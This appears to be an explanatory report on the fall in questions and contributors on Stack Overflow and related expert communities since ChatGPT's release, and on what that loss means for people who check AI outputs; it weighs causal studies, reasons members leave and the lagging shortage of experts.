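# Early warning of collapse in the online expert communities that AI oversight draws on

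## The communities and the oversight that draws on them

An expert community is an online group, such as a question-and-answer site, wiki or forum, whose volunteers produce and correct specialist knowledge in public. Programmers have answered one another's questions on Stack Overflow since 2008. Volunteers write and maintain the encyclopedia Wikipedia, and the discussion site Reddit hosts many groups, some devoted to science or engineering. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have trained their models on text from these communities, and *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the early sources of training data for today's chatbots. The chatbots now answer many questions that people once asked in the communities. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow received 207,169 new questions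 in March 2014 and 969 in September 2026. Some other communities have shrunk far less. Whether this matters to the people who check AI systems depends on what the communities supplied to them.

### One question on Stack Overflow

In 2010 a Stack Overflow user asked how to make a Java program print a number of bytes in readable form, so that 123,456,789 bytes would appear as "123.5 MB". Lundblad (2019) recounts in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* that the one answer already posted tried each unit in turn, from the largest down, until one fitted. Lundblad, a programmer who was then trying to earn points on the site, saw that logarithms would give the unit directly and posted a few lines of code that used them.

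Other members then voted, and Lundblad's answer eventually collected more than a thousand upvotes. An upvote marks a post as useful and well researched, and Stack Overflow describes voting as the main way in which the community governs the site from day to day. Votes also earn the author points, called reputation, and members with enough reputation gain privileges such as voting and editing without review. The asker can also accept one answer, which puts a checkmark beside it and gives its author 15 points. According to the help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the checkmark means that the answer worked for the asker personally, which is a narrower claim than that the answer is correct. Many askers never come back to accept an answer, so the site decided in 2008 to count a question as answered once any answer had a single upvote, as Stack Overflow's *Ok Now Define Answered*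 (2008) explains.

At any time after an answer is posted, members can comment to point out a fault or edit the answer themselves. According to the help page *Why can people edit my posts?*, a newcomer's edit waits in a queue until reviewers approve it, while trusted members can change the text at once. The site keeps every version in a public history, so others can undo a bad edit. Stack Overflow's *In Defense of Editing* (2009) calls editing the backbone of the site and contrasts it with "just another forum".

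A community leaves behind an archive of questions, answers, articles and edit histories. One research copy of Stack Overflow's archive, which Wiratsin, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) used for *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements*, held 51 million posts in 81.5 million versions at the end of 2020. Programmers copy from this archive freely. In 2018 Sebastian Baltes published a comparison of Java code from Stack Overflow with public projects on GitHub, where programmers share their code. He found that Lundblad's answer was the most copied.

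The code was also wrong. Given 999,999 bytes, it printed "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". When Lundblad went through the page in 2019, all 22 answers to the question had the same bug or a variation of it. Over a thousand people had approved the answer, and thousands of copies were in circulation, before its author described the fault nine years later. Voting tests an answer on the cases that readers happen to try, and few readers try a case like this one. This kind of checking is much better than none, but it doesn't ensure that material from an expert community is correct.

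The people on the site change too, and some askers later become answerers. Bachschi, Hannák and colleagues (2020), in *From Asking to Answering*, studied the 1.19 million members who had made at least five posts by July 2019. About 40% of them began with an answer. Overall, however, members posted their first answer later than they would have if their questions and answers had come in random order, which the researchers tested by shuffling each member's posts a hundred times. Most members who answered once answered again, but 31.5% of those studied never answered. The site also could not rely on a fixed core of answerers. *Quantifying the relationship between specialisation and reputation in an online platform* (2021) traces the site's growth to turnover. Of the people who only asked or only answered in one year, a minority did the same the next year, and larger numbers of newcomers replaced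 those who left.

Skeet (2018), in *Stack Overflow Culture*, describes a mismatch of goals between askers, who want to get past a problem as fast as possible, and answerers, who want to add to a lasting resource. A chatbot serves the asker's goal very well but does nothing for the answerer's because, as Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, no community member scrutinises a private exchange with an AI system and no searchable archive preserves it.

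### Wikis and forums

Volunteers write one wiki article per subject without waiting for anyone to ask a question. Other volunteers revise it, and the history keeps the earlier versions. Joel Spolsky, a co-founder of Stack Overflow, wrote in *Announcing Stack Overflow for Teams* that people write wiki pages in the hope that they will one day help someone, whereas an answer helps a particular person immediately. Helping a particular person is a strong motive for answerers, but it also makes a question-and-answer site fragile in a way that a wiki is not, because answerers have nothing to do if askers stay away. A Wikipedia editor can keep improving an article whether or not anybody has asked about it.

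A discussion forum is closer to a conversation. Members reply to one another in threads, and on traditional forums they cannot edit each other's posts, so a correction appears as a later reply that a reader may never reach. A participant in *Community Editing*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, singles out this inability to edit as holding forums back. Forums do offer social contact, though some offer more than others. A column in Communications of the ACM contrasts the comparatively social Reddit with Stack Overflow, which is notorious for its focus on pure information exchange.

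### What oversight takes from them

Oversight is everything people do to check, grade and correct AI outputs, in training and in use. A nurse who asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet for patients and strikes out a wrong dose is doing oversight. Ground truth is an answer that people trust enough to mark AI outputs against, like a teacher's answer key for a spelling test. An evaluator is a person skilled enough in a subject to tell good AI output from bad. A plumber, unlike most tenants, can see that a chatbot's instructions for changing a valve would flood the kitchen. Preference data are records of which of several answers people judged better, and developers use them to train and test AI models. When a chatbot shows two replies and the user clicks on the better one, the click becomes preference data.

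Oversight may draw both checked material and skilled people from expert communities. An accepted answer can serve as imperfect ground truth, and votes on rival answers amount to preference data. People who answer questions and correct others in public also practise the skills of an evaluator. The extent to which oversight depends on either the material or the people is disputed. In an October 2026 statement quoted by Slashdot (2026), Stack Overflow's management says that its "human-validated content" trains and improves AI models, but the company has an interest in that view. A developer can also test a program by running it, or pay specialists to grade answers in private, neither of which requires a public forum.

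### Three kinds of loss

"Decline" can mean fewer posts, fewer capable contributors, or an archive that people no longer correct. These tend to occur together but don't have to, and they matter to oversight for different reasons.

The number of posts can fall without any loss of knowledge or expertise. If somebody who needs to format a byte count today asks a chatbot instead of posting the 2010 question again, Stack Overflow has one post fewer, but its archive is no worse and Lundblad is as able to answer as before. Stack Overflow's management offers roughly this defence in the statement on Slashdot, arguing that the gloomy predictions confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of developers reported visiting less often for simple questions. The defence is sound for questions that the archive already answers,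 but it fails for questions about software that did not exist when the archive was growing.

A site can lose capable contributors without its post count falling. Kim and colleagues sorted Stack Overflow's members by their activity in the year before the chatbot ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Among people with at least ten posts, they classed those whose posts were at least 80% questions as consumers and those whose posts were at least 80% answers as producers. In the year after the release, consumers wrote more answers than before and producers wrote fewer, and askers accepted a smaller share of the consumers' answers. If the two shifts had been equal in size, the total number of answers would have stayed the same even though the practised answerers were writing less. Some of the change may have nothing to do with chatbots, because people selected for a lopsided year will usually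 be less lopsided in the next one. That weakens the finding as evidence about causes, but a stable total could hide the loss of practised answerers whatever the cause.

Another way to look for this loss is to measure how experienced the answerers are. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, a sister site for developers who work with the Ethereum blockchain, the median reputation of people who wrote accepted answers fell from 9,693 to 1,641, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). It recovered somewhat in 2024 and 2025, but on a small number of questions. The drop probably overstates the loss, because the researchers used reputation as of the date they exported the data, and people who answered in 2016 had had years longer to collect points than people who answered in 2025.

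Correction can fail even on a busy site, and here the evidence is firmer. In 2017 people were still posting heavily on Stack Overflow, which held some 15 million questions and 23 million answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched the site's data from that August for answers with comments calling them obsolete, deprecated or out of date. They found 52,177, though a manual check showed that about a quarter of such hits were false alarms. Members had updated only 20.5% of the 669 genuine cases that the researchers examined closely.

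Wiratsin and colleagues summarise a more favourable result from Sheikhaei and colleagues. Within 24 hours, authors or other members had dealt with 55.3% of the comments that requested an update, although 36.5% were still waiting after a year. The two studies counted different things, since a request for an update may concern any bug and need not mean that the answer is out of date. By either count, a large share of known faults stayed in place during the site's good years. The comments often contained the correction, but *RAG-Reflect* (2026) observes that most readers look at the answer instead. An archive can therefore become less useful for oversight even while new posts arrive at a healthy rate, and a monitor that counted only posts would miss the decline.

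### Difference-in-differences

To say that chatbots caused a fall, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without them. Several studies of expert communities do this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a similar unexposed group. In an invented example, programming Sites A and B are the same size, but only members of Site A can use a new chatbot.

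| | Posts per week before | Posts per week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A (chatbot available) | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Site B (no chatbot) | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |

Site B lost 100 posts a week with no chatbot to blame, perhaps because programmers everywhere were asking less. The method supposes that Site A would have lost the same 100 anyway and attributes only the remainder to the chatbot:

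(700 − 1,000) − (900 − 1,000) = −200 posts a week.

Without the chatbot, Site A would have had 900 posts. It ended up with about 22% fewer. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given a drop of 30%.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the two sites would have moved in step without the chatbot, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't observe this directly, because they can't see Site A's year without the chatbot, but they can check whether the sites moved together beforehand. Suppose that 80 of Site B's 100 lost posts were due to a quarrel among its moderators. Without the quarrel, Site B would have had 980 posts, and the estimate for the chatbot would have been −280. The method would therefore have understated the effect by 80 posts a week. It would also understate the effect if some members of Site B had found a way to use the chatbot.

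In the best-known application of this design, from economics, Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) uses this case to explain the design. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) applies it to Stack Overflow, comparing the site with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less capable. The result is only as credible as the assumption that these other sites would have kept pace with Stack Overflow if ChatGPT had not been released.

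A difference-in-differences estimate measures damage that has already happened. That is enough to settle what chatbots did to a community, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to protect one, particularly if a shrinking community can reach a point past which its own decline drives away the people who might have revived it. The central question is therefore whether anyone could tell in advance that such a community is nearing a decline it cannot reverse.

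## How far Stack Overflow has fallen and how much of it chatbots caused

Anyone can count the questions on Stack Overflow, because the company lets the public query its database through a web page called the Stack Exchange Data Explorer. KIberblick published these counts from a query whose data run to 24 October 2026:

| Month | New questions | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | |
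| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 | −47% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −84% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −77% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −77% |

The query returned 808 questions for October 2026 up to the 24th, a pace of about 1,000 for the whole month. The site received more than 6,600 questions on an average day in March 2014. At the October 2026 pace, it would take nearly seven months to receive that many.

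Nearly half of the decline in Stack Overflow's monthly questions came before ChatGPT was released. The monthly count fell by about 98,000 between its peak and November 2022, and by about 108,000 afterwards. The first drop was 47% over almost nine years, and the second was 99% of what remained in under four years. Chatbots can therefore look responsible for about half of the decline or nearly all of it, depending on whether it is measured in number of questions or in percentages.

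### Why published counts differ

The Data Explorer holds only questions that still exist, so a month's count falls when somebody deletes a question posted that month. In early August 2026 PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported 1,442 questions for July. A week later Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) gave 1,304 for the same month, and KIberblick's October query gave 1,175. July's count therefore fell by nearly a fifth in under three months. Older months have had years of deletions, so comparing a recent month with 2014 understates the fall, as PPC Land points out.

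Deletion doesn't explain every discrepancy. For December 2025, Tangermann's *Stack Underflow* gave 3,607 questions, PPC Land's August query gave 3,314, and KIberblick's October query gave 4,166. Deletion can only lower a count, so it can't account for the rise of about 850 between August and October. The two outlets also disagree about June 2026 (1,076 against 1,705), although they agree to within 35 questions for March 2014 and December 2024. Neither explains the gap. It doesn't change the overall picture, but it matters to anyone looking for a turning point, because questions rose by 34% from June to July 2026 on PPC Land's figures and fell by 31% on KIberblick's.

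Charts that include the current month can also mislead, by showing a sudden plunge when the month is merely incomplete. PPC Land's query returned 40 questions for August 2026 because the month had barely begun. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* avoids this problem by counting only complete months.

### The decline before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014, but the site still received more than two million questions a year through 2017. PPC Land's annual totals were above that level from 2013 to 2017, with a high of 2,183,926 in 2016. They then fell to 1,755,877 in 2019, rose slightly in the pandemic year of 2020 and fell to 1,336,266 in 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that questions and answers together fell from roughly 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000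 in 2022.

Many users blame strict moderation for the decline. *Stack overflow is almost dead*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, dates the decline from 2014, when moderators began to close more questions and close them faster. Its author stopped asking questions at around that time because the site felt unwelcoming. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation. Such treatment probably drove some people away. But the site had its best year in 2016, so if moderation hurt it, the effect was probably slow. Moderators also became quicker to remove poor questions, which would lower the question count even if people were asking as much as before.

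Another proposed cause is saturation. The archive now holds about 24 million questions, so a programmer with a common problem can usually find the answer by searching and has no reason to post. On this view, part of the decline reflects the site's success. Saturation fits a gradual decline well, but it cannot explain a loss of questions about new software.

Rivals may have contributed too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* mentions video tutorials and programming groups on Discord and Telegram, which developers began joining around 2020 and where asking questions was more relaxed. The newsletter also notes that questions fell faster from June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Much of that acceleration was probably the end of the lockdown bump. Excluding 2020, annual questions fell 20% between 2016 and 2019 and 24% between 2019 and 2022, which is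 only slightly faster.

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) describes low user retention and declining contributions as long-standing problems that ChatGPT made worse. The annual totals support this. The number of questions fell by about 9% a year from 2019 to 2022, then by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. At the earlier rate of decline, users would have asked about a million questions in 2025 instead of the 108,981 they did ask. This projection is crude, but the gap is far too large to be an artefact of the method. The causal studies try to establish how much of the faster decline after 2022 was due to ChatGPT.

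### Estimates for the first months

The simplest approach is to compare the number of questions asked before and after ChatGPT's release. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, found 674,425 questions in the five months before it and 578,115 in the five months after, a drop of 14%. This figure includes any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT, and it compares summer and autumn with winter and spring.

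Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used difference-in-differences with four comparison sites: Stack Overflow's Russian-language version, the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, and two mathematics sites, one for university-level questions and one for research. Their model is

log(posts on site *p* in week *t*) = α*ₚ* + λ*ₜ* + β × Treated*ₚₜ* + error.

The term α*ₚ* accounts for permanent differences in size between sites, and λ*ₜ* accounts for anything that affected all of them in the same week, such as Christmas. Treated equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 in every other case, so β measures the extra change on Stack Overflow. The estimate for β was −0.163, which is a fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%, because the model uses logarithms.

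The 2023 preprint of the same study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, put the decline at 16%, while the published paper's abstract puts it at 25%. The figures differ because each version leads with a different estimate, not because the evidence became stronger. The 16% is an average over roughly the first six months, including the early weeks when few programmers had started using the chatbot. A second version of the model estimates the effect separately for each week and shows a steady decline that begins about eight weeks after the release and levels off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. The preprint already reported both figures, and the average in the published paper is 15%.

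Both headline figures refer to posts. For questions alone, the published average is a 10% fall, but this is much less certain, as the standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 1%. The monthly counts reported in the news are of questions, so the better-established result, for posts, doesn't measure quite the same thing.

Before ChatGPT's release, activity on the comparison sites moved much as it did on Stack Overflow, and the result held when the researchers allowed each site its own trend. The free version of ChatGPT did badly on advanced school mathematics exams at the time. It was also officially unavailable in Russia and China, but some programmers there used it through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Because this use makes the estimate too small, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound.

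That is a little too confident, because other errors could run in the opposite direction. The period before the release includes the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which is visible in the data. If the Russian site was unusually quiet that spring and later recovered, Stack Overflow's relative fall would look too large. The result holds without the Russian and Chinese sites, but then the only comparison left is with mathematics sites. Activity in university mathematics presumably follows the academic year, and the months studied include a summer vacation before the release but none after it. This too could make the comparison sites look healthier after November 2022 for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

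Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared daily question counts for Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with counts for the same months a year earlier, to control for seasonal variation. Questions fell markedly after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise the drop as roughly 20% within 15 weeks. The comparison accounts for a steady long-term decline, which affects both winters, but not for anything else new in the second winter. A slump in hiring programmers, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT, but Burtch and colleagues found no comparable fall in Reddit's programming groups, which is evidence against that explanation. ChatGPT's effect was also larger for very popular topics, so an estimate from the top 50 may exaggerate the loss for the site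 as a whole.

The same study used a technique called synthetic control to estimate the effect on visits to the site. The researchers built a weighted combination of sites from the 1,000 most popular, chosen so that its traffic closely matched Stack Overflow's before the release, and used it to predict Stack Overflow's traffic without ChatGPT. Actual traffic was about a million people a day, or 12%, below the prediction. Another study, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, used several research designs and estimated the loss of questions at 14% on average and 28% by May 2023.

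| Study | Stand-in for a world without ChatGPT | Measure | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues | Previous five months | Questions | 14%, with no correction for trend or season |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Four other sites | Posts | 15% on average, 25% by late April 2023 |
| Burtch and colleagues | Same months a year earlier | Questions in 50 topics | About 20% within 15 weeks |
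| Burtch and colleagues | Weighted mix of other websites | Visits | 12% |
| *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* | Several designs | Questions | 14% on average, 28% by May 2023 |

The studies' designs have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all err in the same direction by the same amount. By spring 2023, ChatGPT had probably reduced activity on Stack Overflow by between a fifth and a quarter, give or take a few percentage points.

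### Why the estimates stop in 2023

The 25% is a share of posts, not the share of the decline that chatbots caused. A 25% loss from the 109,120 questions asked in November 2022 would leave about 82,000 a month, but the site received 969 in September 2026. Almost all of that further drop happened after the studies' data end, so they don't cover it.

Rerunning the same statistical models on newer data would not give a reliable estimate either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues extended their series of weekly posts to spring 2024, when it had fallen to about 30,000, but they chose not to extend the causal estimate. Capable AI models had become available in Russia and China, and AI models in general had become much better at mathematics, so the comparison sites were now exposed too. Suppose that chatbots eventually cut posts by 90% on Stack Overflow and by 80% on the comparison sites. Stack Overflow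 would keep 10% of its posts and the others 20%, so the estimated fall would be only 50%. The design used by Burtch and colleagues fails even sooner, from December 2023, because it compares each month with the same month a year earlier, when ChatGPT was already available.

The AI tools developers use, and how many developers use them, have also changed. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 44% of the developers in its annual survey used AI tools in 2023 and 79% did in 2025. Use of AI agents, which carry out programming tasks themselves, rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Huxiu argues that assistants built into programming software remove the need to ask a question, since the programmer never has to put the problem into words. Estimates of how chatbots affected Stack Overflow in early 2023 are therefore of little use for judging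 the effect of these newer tools.

Chatbots and the tools built on them are very probably the main cause of the fall since 2022, though nobody can give a defensible percentage for their share. Poleg warns against attributing everything after 2022 to AI, pointing to the moderators' strike of 2023 and the changes in policy on AI-written content that followed. The warning is fair, but neither event looks big enough to explain losses that were still growing in 2025. Strict moderation, saturation and Discord were all present before ChatGPT, when the site was losing about 9% a year.

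There may be no exact figure for the share of the decline that chatbots caused. A programmer who left because ChatGPT was politer than the moderators would have stayed if ChatGPT had not existed or if the moderators had been politer. Chatbots may also have caused some of the later losses indirectly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that experienced members have less to gain from answering once fewer developers are there to see their answers. If that is right, chatbots started a decline that the shrinking audience then continued.

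### The company's reply

On 28 October 2026, the news that Stack Overflow was receiving fewer than 1,000 questions a month drew about 700 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The next day, the company's senior vice-president of community published a reply titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". In the long excerpt on Slashdot, the vice-president does not dispute the count or give another one, but points to the archive's value for AI models and argues that the public question-and-answer site is only one part of the company and that developers still come to ask advanced questions and to check the answers they get from AI systems.

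This is plausible as a defence of the business. PPC Land notes that the question count doesn't measure how many people read the site. The archive also contains some 36 million answers. The company sells access to it as Stack Data Licensing, and OpenAI became a partner in 2024. People can keep reading old answers, and AI developers can keep paying for them, for years after the last new question. The income should shrink as the archive ages, though perhaps slowly.

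The claim about advanced questions is true only of their share of all questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, also find that harder questions make up a larger share of those still asked. But the site received only 4,166 questions in December 2025, less than 4% of the number in November 2022. Even if all of them were advanced, the number of advanced questions could have risen only if they made up less than 4% of the total before ChatGPT.

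The reply also lists new products, including one that lets AI agents exchange and verify solutions. Another, Stack Internal, collects a client company's knowledge and calls in specialists when something needs checking. This is real expert checking, but the results go to the client's employees and AI agents. Outsiders cannot read them or point out mistakes the way any member could on the public site.

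## Which questions and which contributors disappear first

Easy questions have disappeared from Stack Overflow much faster than hard ones. Han and colleagues sampled 30 Python questions a day from November 2020 to November 2025, 54,600 in all, and used an AI model to classify each as basic, intermediate or advanced. Basic questions made up 33% of the sample before ChatGPT's release and about 7% three years after it. The advanced share rose from 15% to 54%.

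The finding that questions got harder is well supported, but they may not have become as much harder as the jump in the share of advanced questions suggests. Four trained annotators classed 324 questions by hand, and all four agreed on only 124. The researchers tested the model against those 124, so the test left out the 200 questions on which the annotators disagreed. Han and colleagues also measured the complexity of the code in the questions by counting its decision points, such as branches and loops. Across 13 languages, complexity ended up only about 5% above its earlier trend.

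### A rising share of a falling total

Han and colleagues write that difficult questions "become more common", which is true of their share of all questions but not of their number. The same applies to the company's claim about advanced questions. Applying the Python shares to KIberblick's counts for the whole site gives about 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022 (15% of 109,120) and 2,250 in December 2025 (54% of 4,166), a fall of 86%. By the same estimate, basic questions fell by 99%, from about 36,000 to under 300.

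The rest of the site may not match Python, but the conclusion doesn't depend on these exact figures. Han and colleagues estimate a smaller overall loss, with questions in 30 languages falling about 80% below their earlier trend. At that rate, advanced questions would still be down by more than a quarter, even though their share rose about 3.6-fold.

For a few months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow received more questions that combined topics in new ways. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University analysed 9.3 million questions from the site, dating from 2018 to 2023. They called a question novel if its tags, the topic labels that askers attach, had never appeared together before. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, novel questions rose by 3.9% after the release, or about 1,672 a month, while questions on existing topics fell by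 13.4%, or 10,669 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total.

The increase cannot have lasted, because the whole site now receives fewer questions a month than the increase added. A new combination of tags is also a weak sign of a new problem. A simple question counts as novel if a beginner gives it an odd pair of tags, and every new product adds a new tag.

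Chatbots presumably do best on subjects with plenty of training text. To test this, Han and colleagues compared the tags that had the most and the fewest questions before ChatGPT. They concluded that easy questions declined almost entirely on the common tags, but their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. After the release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points on the common tags and 0.11 on the rare ones. Only the change on the common tags was statistically significant, but the rare tags account for about 0.2% of all tag use, so their estimate is bound to be noisy. The comparison between programming languages is better evidence. All 30 declined, and languages with larger archives generally declined more, although archive size explained only about a quarter of the variation.

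Questions about new software also come disproportionately from the people who answer. In the year after ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of questions from members whom Kim and colleagues class as producers had a tag created after the release, compared with 1.9% of questions from consumers. A site that loses its answerers therefore loses some of the people most likely to raise new problems.

### Newcomers and established members

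Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University followed seven smaller sites in the Stack Exchange network, to which Stack Overflow belongs, from 2016 to 2025. They measured newcomer retention, the share of newcomers still active a year after they arrived. SmarterArticles (2026), in *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question*, gives their results:

| Sites | Before generative AI | After | Change in percentage points |
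|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | −5.5 |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | −3.0 |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | −1.8 |

The researchers expected the largest loss on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Science sites, where many answers consist of code that a chatbot can write and a user can check. Retention there fell by nearly half, but chatbots may not have caused the whole drop, since retention also fell on Cooking and Travel. Using Cooking and Travel as the unexposed group gives a difference-in-differences estimate of −5.5 − (−1.8) = −3.7 points, which implies that retention would have been 9.7% without chatbots and ended up 38% lower. If retention would instead have fallen by the same proportion as on Cooking and Travel, the effect is about 29%. Both estimates are too low if cooks and travellers have also switched to chatbots.

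Du and colleagues describe a larger effect on sites where knowledge is easier to put into code or formulas. But Cooking and Travel lost a slightly larger share of their retention (26%) than the three science sites (24%). The evidence for a gradient therefore comes from only two sites, one of which is about AI. ChatGPT's release may have drawn curious visitors to that site who were never likely to stay.

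Regulars (members with at least ten recorded events) were much steadier. On the Artificial Intelligence and Data Science sites, their one-year retention went from 57.7% to 54.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The number of regulars still shrank because too few newcomers arrived to replace those who left.

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that high-reputation members left at an accelerating rate after generative AI tools spread in 2022. *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (InfrastructureNews, 2026) adds that less established contributors tended to leave first, but their departures did not speed up in the same way. Experts' departure rate was catching up with that of other contributors, so the finding does not mean that experts were leaving in larger proportions.

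| | Ching | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Communities | Stack Overflow | Seven smaller sites |
| Period | 17 months | 2016 to 2025 |
| Established members | High reputation | Ten or more recorded events |
| Measure | How fast members left | Share still active after a year |

These differences are large enough for both findings to be true. A beginner could reach ten events within a month, whereas earning 10,000 reputation points usually takes years. If many top experts left, the average for Du's regulars might therefore hardly change. Small sites also have few regulars, which makes a moderate loss hard to detect.

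Du and colleagues saw newcomer retention nearly halve, but Ching saw no comparable acceleration among less established members. This difference is harder to explain, though the two groups may have contained different people. Someone who asks one question and never returns counts as a lost newcomer in Du's figures, but may never have been active enough to enter a sample of contributors.

*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier studies that differed in a similar way. Burtch and colleagues found losses mainly among new users, while Li and Kim found that answers fell mainly among heavy users. New users mostly ask questions and heavy users mostly answer them, so which group a researcher notices leaving will tend to depend on whether they count questions or answers.

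### From asking to answering

Kim and colleagues found that the average active consumer wrote more answers after ChatGPT's release. However, the number of consumers who wrote at least one answer fell from 7,308 in the year before the release to 3,413 in the year after. The average rose largely because the people who stopped had been writing fewer answers than the people who continued.

The same data can be used to measure directly how often askers become answerers. About 4,000 consumers wrote no answers in the year before the release, and 611 of them, or 15%, wrote at least one in the year after. It is unclear whether 15% is low, because Kim and colleagues don't give the equivalent figure for earlier years. Chatbots also can't have caused the whole drop from 7,308 to 3,413, since many members selected for being active in one year are less active in the next. Repeating the calculation for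 each year since the site opened would show how much of the drop was normal, and the public archive contains all the data needed.

### Why members leave

Newcomers and experts probably leave for different reasons. Newcomers most likely leave because chatbots now handle the easy questions that used to bring them back. A beginner would ask something simple, get help, return with a harder problem and eventually answer other beginners. Without easy questions, beginners have less reason to visit and fewer chances to practise answering. Du and colleagues found that the share of askers who were posting for the first time fell by similar amounts on all three groups of sites, and concluded that AI "shapes who returns more than who first arrives".

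Chatbots may also change which newcomers arrive. Someone with many beginner's problems can now take them all to a chatbot, while the person who does post may have one obscure problem and no reason to come back. This explanation fits research by Gutt and Quinn, who found that switching to ChatGPT depends on how complex the question is and how the asker used forums before (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). If this filtering is the main reason newcomers don't stay, treating them more kindly would do little for retention.

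Ching proposes that experts lose recognition through what he calls "signal compression". Once anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with AI, real expertise stands out less and experts have less reason to display it. Part of this is well supported. Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer a sample of the site's questions and found that consumers' answers came to resemble the model's after ChatGPT's release, while producers' answers hardly changed.

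Askers could apparently still tell the difference. At the release, the share of producers' answers that askers accepted rose by about two percentage points, while the share of consumers' answers accepted fell. By this measure, experts got more recognition per answer, which doesn't fit Ching's explanation well. They may still have felt less valued, or minded having fewer readers. Qiu, a researcher quoted by Warrington College of Business, argues that AI tools can even increase participation if sites integrate them thoughtfully.

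Some experts also stopped trusting the company. Stack Overflow had banned AI-generated answers in December 2022, and volunteer moderators enforced the ban. On 29 May 2023 the company privately asked moderators to stop flagging AI content, and the next day published a conflicting policy. On 1 June moderators began organising a strike on a private Discord server, and other members joined after a public petition opened on 5 June. Strikers stopped moderating and contributing. The company made matters worse by halting the data dump, the free copy of the archive that many volunteers saw as a guarantee their work would remain public.

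Wu and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages about the dispute and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They traced the anger to years before ChatGPT, when the company increasingly made rules without consulting the volunteers who had to apply them. A 2019 dispute over the company's removal of a moderator had already damaged trust. From August 2023 some members moved to the rival sites Codidact and TopAnswers, and others made their own copies of the archive. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity gain, community strain*, also point to vandalism of the site's content as a sign of the rift.

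Interviews can explain why committed members were angry, but not how many left. The timing gives some idea of how much the strike mattered. Kim and colleagues found that producers' answers dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, six months before the strike, so the strike can't explain the initial drop. It could have contributed to the further decline in the following months, and to the accelerating departures that Ching found if his 17 months extended far enough into 2023. The strike is a poor explanation for the loss of newcomers, most of whom had probably never heard of it.

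### Why a shortage of experts comes later

A site can lose newcomers for years before it runs short of experts, because today's experts joined long ago. Suppose that 10,000 people join an invented site every year. After one year 11.5% of them are still active, and from then on 80% of the remaining members stay each year. If a member becomes an expert after five years, the site has a steady 2,355 experts. Now suppose that newcomer retention drops to 6.0%, as it did on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Science sites, for everyone who joins from year 0 onwards:

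| Year | Experts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 2,355 | none |
| 5 | 2,130 | −10% |
| 7 | 1,806 | −23% |
| 10 | 1,524 | −35% |

The problem does not show in the number of experts for the first five years, and a fix takes as long to show. If the site restored its old retention rate for people joining in year 5, the number of experts would keep falling until year 9, because the new members would need five years to become experts.

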